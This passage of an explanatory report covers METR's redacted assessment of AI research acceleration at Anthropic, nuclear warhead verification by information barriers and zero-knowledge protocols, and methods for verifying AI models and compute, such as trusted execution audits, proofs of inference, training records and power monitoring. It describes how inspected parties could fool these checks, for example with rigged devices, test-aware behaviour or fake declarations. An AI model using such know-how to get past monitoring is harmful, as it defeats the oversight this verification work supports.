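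Secrecy does not explain the wording. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from "roughly two" that it couldn't learn from "less than two", since neither phrase describes a method. Anthropic could have kept all its data confidential and still told the public how unsure it was.

Anthropic's figure in August and METR's in November measure different things. Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress in an earlier period. Suppose Anthropic is improving its models exactly twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, its speed would be 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI makes it 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Both "twice as fast as before" and "less than doubled by AI" would then be true. This calculation ignores any help Anthropic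 was already getting from AI in the earlier period.

### What a redaction summary lets readers check

METR begins its recent reports with a redaction summary, which briefly states whether the company's redactions affected METR's conclusions. This is much better than redacting passages without saying so, because it tells readers how much to rely on the published evidence, and companies know that METR may tell people if they remove a crucial passage.

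Readers cannot check the conclusion from the summary. They know that the missing evidence persuaded METR, but not how strongly, or whether some of it contradicted the conclusion. They also cannot tell whether the company needed to remove it.

| Work | What METR told readers about omissions | What readers still had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic marked the deletions; two kinds were material, and METR agreed with removing them | METR's reading of the effective-compute estimate and of the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 |
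| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Apart from what the report noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions | METR's judgement of what was important; whether any company had withdrawn |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, May 2026 | The report contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but relied on non-public evidence | Anthropic's summaries of that evidence and its reasons for leaving it out |
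| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence; a table listed important evidence METR could and could not discuss | Whether the missing evidence supports an acceleration of about two |

A company can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything, so a reader who checks only the redactions can miss what was withheld. In the AI research section of its February report, Anthropic summarised the results of internal tests and an employee survey but did not publish the underlying material. METR did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

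METR (2026) nevertheless found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's sample was too small and its questions were not detailed enough. An evaluator can often recognise a weak argument from a fairly short description of the evidence, but it is much harder for a reader to confirm that an argument is strong when the best evidence is missing.

Redactions can leave readers much less certain than the full evidence would. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has really accelerated, and that the redacted evidence would point towards acceleration 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the reader saw that the evidence pointed towards acceleration, and understood it perfectly, they would raise their estimate to 90%.

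Now suppose that the reader hears only the evaluator's verdict, and that the evaluator interprets the evidence correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the evaluator reports acceleration is:

If acceleration is real: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If it is not: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

After hearing that verdict, the reader should put the probability at 74%. These numbers are invented, and a typical reader would interpret raw data less reliably than METR does. But other specialists might interpret it as well as METR, and could catch METR's mistakes if they saw the same evidence.

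Much of the evidence redacted from METR's report had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal for questions this serious. The report did not meet METR's own standard for transparency, because outsiders could not assess the evidence for themselves, compare it with other evidence and reach their own conclusions.

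### Would publishing the evidence make the risk worse?

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

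This is a good argument for hiding methods. If Anthropic has found a way to get much more research from its models, a careless competitor could copy it, and METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up suggests that the method would be worth copying. The argument is weaker for information that shows only how fast Anthropic is moving, such as the growth rate of one measure. A rival may learn from it that faster progress is possible, but METR's main conclusion already shows that. Anthropic also had a financial interest in secrecy, as it was preparing that month to sell shares to the public. Outsiders do not know what Anthropic removed, so they cannot tell how much of it would have helped a competitor.

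Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a stronger conclusion from her colleagues' assessment than Anthropic had drawn in August. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its position under the policy in the following weeks. If the two disagree, readers will need the evidence to decide between them. This is the best practical reason to disclose the evidence, because a threshold offers the public little protection if only the company and an evaluator it invited can tell whether the company has crossed it.

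Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. He also supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. A legislature could examine the evidence without publishing it, which would avoid most of the harm McCandlish described.

On 27 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and was still assessing the trade-off.

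The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's reply shows the weakness in Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic gave reasons for not publishing the evidence but did not explain why a few legislators could not read it privately. It could reasonably worry that politicians and their staff would protect a document less carefully than METR does, but it could reduce that risk by letting them read the report in its London office without taking copies.

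White also mentioned in the letter that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems develop their own successors. To enforce such a limit, a government would have to measure the speed of this process at Anthropic, which would probably require much of the evidence that Anthropic had declined to show the committee.

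## How can a nuclear warhead be checked without revealing its design?

A parliamentary committee could read METR's report in a locked room and keep what it learned to itself, but no nuclear power would let a rival's inspectors study a warhead's plans on those terms. Yet a treaty that limits warheads needs someone to confirm that a sealed container holds one, and the measurement that would prove it also reveals the design. Physicists have worked on this problem for decades, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked to their field for lessons about inspecting AI chips.

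Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) expect the next stage of arms control to cover the warheads themselves, including those in storage. A state could then cheat by handing over fakes for dismantlement and keeping the real weapons.

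A modern warhead contains several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which give off neutrons and gamma rays. The energies of the gamma rays identify the isotopes inside. The strength and direction of the radiation depend on the amount of material, its shape and whatever surrounds it, so a physicist with the full data could work out much of the design. That knowledge could help an enemy find a weakness in the warhead or help another country build its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons.

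### Attributes, templates and a box with two lights

In an attribute check, the two sides agree on a few properties that any warhead of the relevant kind should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspectors learn whether the object has them. In a template check, they learn whether the object gives the same radiation signature as a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.

Both checks usually need an information barrier, a shielded enclosure that holds the radiation detectors and a computer. The computer compares the measurements with the agreed limits or the template, and the inspectors see only a green or red light.

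Such a device could measure plutonium from the neutrons and gamma rays it emits. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases several neutrons at once, so counting neutrons that arrive almost together gives an estimate of the mass of plutonium-240. The gamma rays show the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. If the device finds 180 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, the object also contains 180 / 0.06 = 3,000 grams of plutonium-239, or about 3.2 kg of plutonium in all. If the agreed limits are at least 2 kg of plutonium and a ratio below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material, the light turns green, and the inspectors see only the light and not the measured values.

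But the host in this invented example could remove more than a kilogram of plutonium and still get a green light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that once the limits are fixed, the host knows exactly which diversions will escape detection. Tighter limits would catch more fakes but reveal more about the weapon to the inspectors. A template check would detect the missing kilogram, but it requires a reference warhead that the inspectors have good reason to trust.

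### What two initiatives built

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to place surplus weapons material under IAEA verification. They chose attribute checks, but developed them only for plutonium. According to *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, the Americans demonstrated a device with an information barrier at Los Alamos in June 1999. Its neutron analyser ran standard IAEA software on a Windows desktop computer. This was convenient for a prototype, but a visitor who distrusted the device would have had a great deal of code to check.

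The three parties also specified a joint system called AVNG, which combined neutron counting with gamma-ray measurements. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes its layout, in which everything that might hold classified data sits inside the barrier and all outgoing information passes through at least one filter. Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended. By then the two governments had lost interest, and the parties had never settled how inspectors would establish that the equipment was genuine.

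American scientists had demonstrated one method to a Russian delegation in a separate exercise in 2000. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode, with the readings visible. They then switched the device to secure mode and measured a nuclear weapon component. Finally, the Russians picked one of the earlier samples to be remeasured in secure mode, to see whether the device still gave a consistent answer. A watchdog circuit shut the system down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

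The repeat measurement made crude cheating harder. But it could not rule out a device that gave correct results on test samples and false results on weapons, much as a car's software can detect an emissions test and reduce emissions only during the test.

Britain and Norway studied the question from 2007 to 2015. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so British officials could not show its inspectors a warhead design, however much they trusted them. In a 2009 exercise the countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and Britons the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Scientists from both countries also designed a simple information barrier together. Its prototype checked for the cobalt's gamma rays and showed a red or green light. Cobalt's signal is strong, distinctive and not a military secret, so detecting it was much easier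 than recognising a warhead. The initiative showed that a state without nuclear weapons can help design and rehearse an inspection. Both sides had the barrier's drawings, but an inspector still had to find out whether the device being used matched them.

### Why neither side can bring its own device

A measuring device brought by the inspectors might secretly record or transmit the full radiation data, while one supplied by the host might show the green light for any object. Arms control specialists use "certification" for the host's check that a device leaks nothing, and "authentication" for the inspectors' check that its results are genuine.

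The two checks conflict. The inspectors want to take the device apart after using it, but the host cannot release it because it may still hold classified data. The more thoroughly the barrier hides the measurement, the less evidence the inspectors have that any measurement took place. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, doubt that anyone can ever satisfactorily prove an electronic barrier free of hidden functions.

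Choosing inspection devices at random makes it harder for the host to cheat. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices, and the inspectors pick one at random to use on the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it on the warhead; otherwise they will take it home. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors will take home at least one. The host therefore has at most a 10% chance of cheating undetected, provided that the inspectors can recognise a rigged device when they dismantle it. They might miss a microchip that was altered during manufacture. If the inspectors build the devices instead, the host can protect itself in the same way, by choosing at random which ones to dismantle.

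### Marbles and cups

In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a method in *Nature* whose final data contain no secret, so the measurements do not need to be hidden. They adapted it from zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic procedures that convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game.

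Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. Suppose each holds 37. Out of Bob's sight, she puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket and finds 100 in both. Alice would have made the total 100 whatever number she had started with, so Bob hasn't learned that it was 37.

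Now suppose Alice is cheating, and the second cup holds only 30. She prepares one bucket with 63 marbles and the other with 70, hoping that Bob will match them up as she needs. If he does, he counts 100 in both. If he chooses the other way round, he finds 37 + 70 = 107 in one and 30 + 63 = 93 in the other, and Alice is caught. She has a one in two chance of getting through. If they play again with fresh buckets and Bob chooses at random each time, her chance of surviving k rounds is:

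P = (1/2)^k

That is about 3% after five rounds and 1 in 1,024 after ten.

Bob has to choose after Alice has filled the buckets, because if she knew his choice beforehand, she could match the buckets to the cups correctly every time. Bob also learns from the wrong totals of 107 and 93 that the cups differ by seven marbles, so a failed attempt to cheat reveals information that honest play would not.

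### From marbles to neutrons

In the warhead version, bubbles in neutron detectors take the place of the marbles. Each detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid that are ready to boil. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a bubble that stays in place, so anyone can count the bubbles later without electronics.

The host fires neutrons through a warhead at a bank of these tubes. Fewer neutrons get through where the warhead is dense, and the pattern of bubbles is a kind of X-ray image, which the inspectors must not see. The host therefore prepares the detectors beforehand with the complement of that image:

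preload = N_max − N_ref

N_max is the count a tube would record with nothing in the way, and N_ref is the count it records behind the reference warhead. If N_max is 1,200 and the tube behind the dense centre would record 500, the host preloads it with 700 bubbles. A tube near the edge that would record 900 gets 300. After exposure to an identical warhead, every tube contains about 1,200 bubbles.

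Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection could proceed:

1. The two sides agree on N_max and on the statistical test. The inspectors take some of the detectors home to check that they work as the host claims.
2. The host prepares a set of preloaded detectors for each item, with no inspector present.
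3. The inspectors choose the angle and the neutron energy. They then decide at random which detector set goes with which item, including the reference warhead.
4. Both sides monitor the neutron source during the exposure, each with its own instrument.
5. They count the bubbles and test whether every tube is close enough to N_max. The inspectors can have some detectors reset and exposed again to confirm that they were working.

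The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. Radiation counts typically vary by about the square root of their average. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in the central tube, only the 500 from the warhead would vary, by about 22, while the warhead's 900 in the edge tube would vary by 30. Over many inspections, someone could use this difference to reconstruct the image. The host therefore uses neutrons to create the preloaded bubbles too, so that their number also varies and every total varies by about 35, the square root of 1,200.

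Real measurements are less decisive than marbles, because a fake may pass by luck even when the inspectors have paired it with the wrong detectors. Philippe and colleagues call the highest chance of this β. Suppose a host presents nine identical fakes alongside one genuine reference, with nine detector sets to match the fakes and one to match the reference. The plan works perfectly only if the inspectors happen to give the reference its own set, which has a probability of 1/n for n items. The host's chance of escaping detection is at most:

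P = 1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the probability is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. With only one fake and one reference, it is 0.55 per round. After ten independent rounds, it would fall to about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 1,024 in the marble game.

### Tests on cubes and plates

Philippe and colleagues tried the method at Princeton on 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under an aluminium hood. They used a row of seven detectors to measure four fake arrangements and one identical to the reference. The neutron beam had a single energy and came from a single direction.

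Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a different technique, which can tell isotopes apart. They sent high-energy photons through the object and then into a foil whose composition only the host would know in a real inspection. Each isotope absorbs photons of particular energies, so uranium in the object removes photons that would have made uranium in the foil glow. Detectors measure the remaining glow. Inspectors who don't know how much uranium is in the foil cannot easily work out how much is in the object, but they can compare the result with that of a reference object measured with the same foil. The MIT team used plates of depleted uranium encased in plastic to represent genuine warheads, and replaced some or all of the uranium with lead to make the hoaxes.

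The table shows the probability that random variation alone would make a genuine object differ from the reference by at least as much as each test object did. For the MIT results, the probability is calculated from the number of standard deviations that the paper reports.

| Experiment | Object | Chance of so large a difference if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Identical cubes | 47% |
| Princeton | Left and right swapped | Below 10^-16 |
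| Princeton | One steel cube added | Below 10^-16 |
| Princeton | One steel cube removed | 3 × 10^-16 |
| Princeton | One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |
| MIT | Genuine object, measured again the next day (1.7 standard deviations) | 9% |
| MIT | All uranium replaced with lead (7.9 to 10.7) | Below 10^-14 |
| MIT | Half the uranium replaced with lead (4.6) | About 4 in a million |

Both techniques caught the crude fakes easily. Whether they catch subtler ones depends on where the parties set the alarm. At Princeton, a rule that rejected anything below 1% would have accepted the aluminium substitution. A 5% rule would have caught it but would also have rejected one genuine item in 20. In the MIT tests, an alarm at three standard deviations caught every hoax but would wrongly flag a genuine warhead about 0.3% of the time, or roughly three in a stockpile of 1,000. An alarm at five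 standard deviations would almost never flag a genuine warhead, but it would have missed the half-lead hoax.

These experiments show that the methods can distinguish objects, but each team tested too few objects to show how often its method would fail in practice. Neither team used a warhead or weapons-grade material. Real warheads are thicker than the MIT plates, and the plutonium signal is weaker. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could check their uranium model in 15 to 20 minutes from each angle, but would need around five hours for the hardest plutonium model.

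The original Princeton method reveals almost nothing about a genuine warhead, but its fast neutrons cannot distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from a cheaper grade of the same shape. The MIT method can tell them apart, but it isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspectors see the combined signal from warhead and foil and might extract information about the warhead from it. To limit this, the host can add extra plates whose thickness the inspectors don't know, so they can calculate only an upper limit on the material in the warhead.

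### How to trust the reference warhead

A flat result shows only that the items match each other. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, objected that the items could all match perfectly and still be empty containers. The inspectors need at least one object that they have some independent reason to believe is a warhead.

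The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a launch-ready missile. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes inspectors arriving unannounced at a missile base and selecting a weapon at random, which both sides then escort under seal to where it will be measured. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to fit many of them with fakes. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) mentions a variation in which inspectors compare many warheads, including some from deployed missiles. If some of the warheads from deployed missiles are real and all the items match, they are all real.

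This is a good argument for types of warhead in active service. It is much weaker for a retired type held only in storage, because each design needs its own reference warhead and the inspectors have no working missile to choose one from. Marleau and colleagues add that the reference warhead must be present at each later inspection, so the two sides have to guard it jointly for years. The host would have to leave one of its weapons under partial foreign supervision, which its military may object to even more than the measurement. Vavrek and colleagues leave the question open, because a full answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

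### When an honest test leaks

The Sandia reviewers also found that the method could reveal secrets even if nobody cheats. If the warhead is slightly out of position, the edges of its parts will show up as pairs of tubes, one with too many bubbles and one with too few. A shift too small to notice in one inspection could become visible when the results of many are added together. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspectors would see the preload itself, which is a negative of the secret image.

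Inspectors would also want proof that the equipment rejects fakes, but testing a fake against a real preload would expose part of the secret. Marleau and colleagues suggested pooling the tubes before anyone counts them, so that inspectors can see whether a count is wrong but not where it came from. The researchers were not sure this would be safe, because the amount of variation in the counts might still reveal something.

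The marble game takes little effort to repeat, and repetition gives the inspector good odds of catching a cheat. A neutron measurement may take tens of minutes to hours, and Marleau and colleagues doubted that inspectors could do many more than a few tens of measurements for each warhead. More tests also mean more false alarms, which both governments would find awkward to explain to their publics. If a genuine item fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in ten tests is nearly 10%.

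The reviewers still thought it was valuable for inspectors to choose the detectors late, whatever instrument the parties used. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a later scheme in which the inspector also makes the bubble detectors and records how each one scatters laser light from various angles. Nobody can reproduce a detector's exact arrangement of droplets, so the inspector can use the scattering pattern to recognise a swapped detector. The host may X-ray the detectors and destroy a random sample to make sure they contain nothing else. This comes closer than any electronic barrier to a device that both sides can trust.

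### Tracking warheads instead

Some recent work tracks warheads and puts off measuring what is inside them. Under the Warhead Passport system, which Mayhew and colleagues describe, a state declares where its warheads are, and seals and sensors then show whether any have left the agreed sites. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies cryptography to declarations of this kind, so that a state can prove claims about its warheads without publishing the underlying records. Governments would find this approach easier to accept than measurement, but a convincing fake declared at the start would continue to be counted as a warhead.

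No treaty has yet used any of the systems that measure warheads. Mayhew and colleagues call zero-knowledge methods promising, but warn that they are complex and that negotiators don't know them well. This is a serious handicap, because a minister who doesn't understand why a flat row of bubble counts is proof has little reason to rely on it for national security. A United Nations group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification should begin work in 2027.

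## Which technical methods can check models and chips without revealing them?

AI models are easier than warheads to test without revealing them, because a company can copy a model into a sealed machine, run an inspector's test on it there, and then erase the copy. But the company can run the same model on any suitable computer, including one inspectors don't know about.

Most of the methods begin with a hash, the short string that can also show whether someone has altered a disputed file. A standard hash of the imaginary company's 800 gigabytes of weights is 64 characters long, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The company commits itself to one model by publishing the hash and cannot quietly substitute another.

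Hashing is less safe for short secrets. If the company publishes a hash of its training compute, rounded to two significant figures, there are fewer than 300 possible values between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A rival could hash them all and see which one matches. The company should therefore attach a long random number to the figure before hashing it, and keep that number secret too.

### A sealed test from start to finish

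A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator can't see. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety tests inside one when the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its questions. The steps below broadly follow that design, using an invented case in which an inspector wants to know whether a model gives dangerous answers to more than 2% of 500 questions about pathogens.

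1. The company and the inspector agree on the software that will run the test. They also agree that the only result to leave the machine will be "pass" or "fail". The company publishes a hash of the weights, and the inspector publishes a hash of the questions and the marking code.
2. The protected machine starts the agreed software and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a report that identifies the software and the key, a step known as remote attestation. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the software is what they agreed on.
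3. The company encrypts the weights and the inspector encrypts the test, so that only the protected machine can read them.
4. The machine decrypts both files, hashes them and stops if either hash differs from the published one.
5. The model answers the questions in a sandbox, a closed area that keeps the model and the marking code from interfering with the rest of the software. The marking code finds seven dangerous answers, or 1.4%, so the model passes.
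6. The processor signs a statement linking the two hashes to the word "pass". The machine publishes the statement in a public log and clears its memory.

The test hides the model's weights from the inspector and the questions from the company. The company would probably like to know which seven questions its safeguards failed on, but telling it would reveal part of the test. Limiting the result to one word also protects the company, because malicious marking code could otherwise hide pieces of the weights in a long report.

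Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, which is what AI models normally run on. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from using general-purpose processors, since the protection only about doubled the cost. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times on graphics chips with built-in protection.

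The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the protected memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Compression probably explains part of the gap. This would be a problem for an inspector, because a compressed model could also appear less dangerous than the one customers use. The imaginary company's model would need at least ten graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In 2025 the researchers found no support for protecting a model spread over several chips, though Nvidia has since announced it for newer hardware.

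Both parties must trust the processor's manufacturer, whose key signs the attestation. Cloud companies already sell the necessary equipment, and AI companies have their own reasons to want it. Anthropic announced research on using similar tools to protect model weights and users' data in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. But no regulator appears to have published an audit that used this method on a leading model.

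### Proving which model wrote an answer

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without relying on a chip manufacturer. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that does this while keeping the weights secret.

An old shortcut for checking multiplication helps explain how this is possible. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that table A times table B equals table C. A checker can avoid repeating the whole multiplication by choosing a random column of numbers, r, and testing whether:

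A(Br) = Cr

Say A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the company claims that the second row is (43, 51). If the checker picks r = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), which exposes the error. If the checker picks r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the checker misses the error.

When r consists of random zeros and ones that the company can't predict, the check misses an error at most half the time. Choosing the numbers in r from a very large range makes the chance of missing an error negligible. For tables with 8,000 rows and columns, the check takes roughly 2,700 times fewer multiplications than calculating the product. Modern proof systems extend this idea to the other steps in a model, and zero-knowledge systems add random masking so that the checker learns nothing about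 the weights.

Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. A single H100 graphics chip could prove about 110 tokens per second. Each proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes and covered about 16 million requests.

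Producing proofs with FlashProve took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. This is still much faster than an earlier system called VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds at its average speed, though the two tests may have used different hardware.

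An inspector could also ask for proofs of only some answers. If the company had to prove one answer in 1,000, its computing bill would rise by 7% to 9%. The inspector would have to choose the answers after the company had sent them, so that the company couldn't know in advance which ones it would have to prove.

The main difficulty is that FlashProve doesn't prove the calculation companies normally run. Chips usually work with rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve uses a version of the model that works in whole numbers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that this version's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, the chance that a 100-token answer would match throughout is at most:

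(1 − 0.068)^100 = 0.0009, or about 0.09%

*Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of a model matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest company that serves the ordinary version therefore could not prove most of its answers exactly. It could instead serve the whole-number version, or use a looser matching rule that gives inspectors less assurance. The main benchmark checked only one token per request, although Anthropic found no measurable difference in speed when it checked every token.

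FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, which Anthropic would not show even to METR. Anthropic says the time taken to produce a proof might also leak something about the weights. The company verified the mathematics with the proof assistant Lean, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such proofs could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

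Solberg's system, Sable, proves that a model computed a whole reply correctly, including the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words. It proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, and proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights. It therefore suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

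*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving random samples of the calculations a company runs, so that the company can keep serving its normal model. Under the default settings, the guarantee covers only deviations that affect at least half of the calculation or half of the generated tokens. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proofs. So far, proving a full set of samples has taken 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also accepts less certainty in return for proofs that need less computation. The lower certainty may be enough for an inspectorate that checks often and punishes violations heavily.

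### Checking how a company trained its model

A proof that a model produced an answer does not show how the company trained the model. To make training checkable, the company can save a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the data, settings and random numbers it used in between. It publishes hashes of these records as training proceeds. Later, an inspector picks some intervals at random. For each one, a protected machine loads the checkpoint from the start of the interval, repeats the recorded training and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed records of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), and Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to international inspections of large training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

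Suppose the company divides its training into 1,000 intervals and the inspectors repeat 20 of them, which takes 2% of the original computing. If 50 intervals have false records, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If only ten are false, the chance is 18%. The company would also have to store 800 terabytes of checkpoints for the weights alone, and several times more for the other numbers it needs to resume training.

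Repeating a training run doesn't usually give exactly the same weights, because different chips and software round numbers differently. Inspectors can allow small differences, but if they allow too much, they might miss a real change. Researchers are trying to reproduce each chip's rounding exactly, which requires a detailed understanding of its circuits.

A successful check is strong evidence that the declared data and methods produced the declared model. It also confirms how much computing that training run used. The inspector sees only the hashes and whether the checkpoints matched, and must trust the machine that did the comparison. The machine could also search the training data for forbidden material. Even a perfect match would not rule out that the company had trained other models.

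Zero-knowledge proofs of training would remove the need for a protected machine, but they are much too slow to cover a whole training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving one 512-token challenge takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, each challenge would take 14 to 16 hours for the imaginary company's model, and its 15 trillion tokens contain about 29 billion 512-token pieces.

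### Measuring power and network traffic

Inspectors can monitor some of a data centre's activity from outside the computers, without recording any content. An electricity meter shows how hard the chips might be working, and network monitors show how much data they exchange.

The imaginary company's 16,000 chips could perform 9.0 × 10^25 operations in 65 days at their peak speed. If inspectors could tell from the power readings only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of that speed, they would estimate between 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 operations. They could tell that the company stayed under a limit of 10^26, but not whether it stayed under a limit of 4 × 10^25. Inspectors also cannot tell from power readings whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

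Network traffic can help inspectors tell whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Groups of chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. A full set of updates takes up about as much space as the weights themselves, whereas a customer's question and answer take up a few kilobytes. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating answers and the updates are less frequent.

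These measurements use ordinary instruments and cost little compared with running a data centre. Inspectors would have to trust the meters and be sure they had found every cable. The company would want to limit how often the meters report, because readings taken many times a second could reveal the timing of its training steps and help a rival work out its methods, while a daily total reveals much less. Nobody appears to have tested whether such measurements would satisfy two rival states.

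### A data centre that both sides trust

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that could show which model the chips were running, which total traffic does not reveal. The system captures evidence that identifies each forward pass (one run of data through a model), along with the hardware and the time. Trusted machines then repeat selected work and check whether the results match.

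The trusted machines could be in a small data centre that both sides have inspected. A developer might claim that its chips were only answering customers with an approved model. If that is true, rerunning a sample of the work on the trusted machines should give the same answers. Rerunning one-thousandth of the work of 16,000 chips would take only 16 chips of the same kind. The inspectors would see whether the results matched, but not the questions, the answers or the weights.

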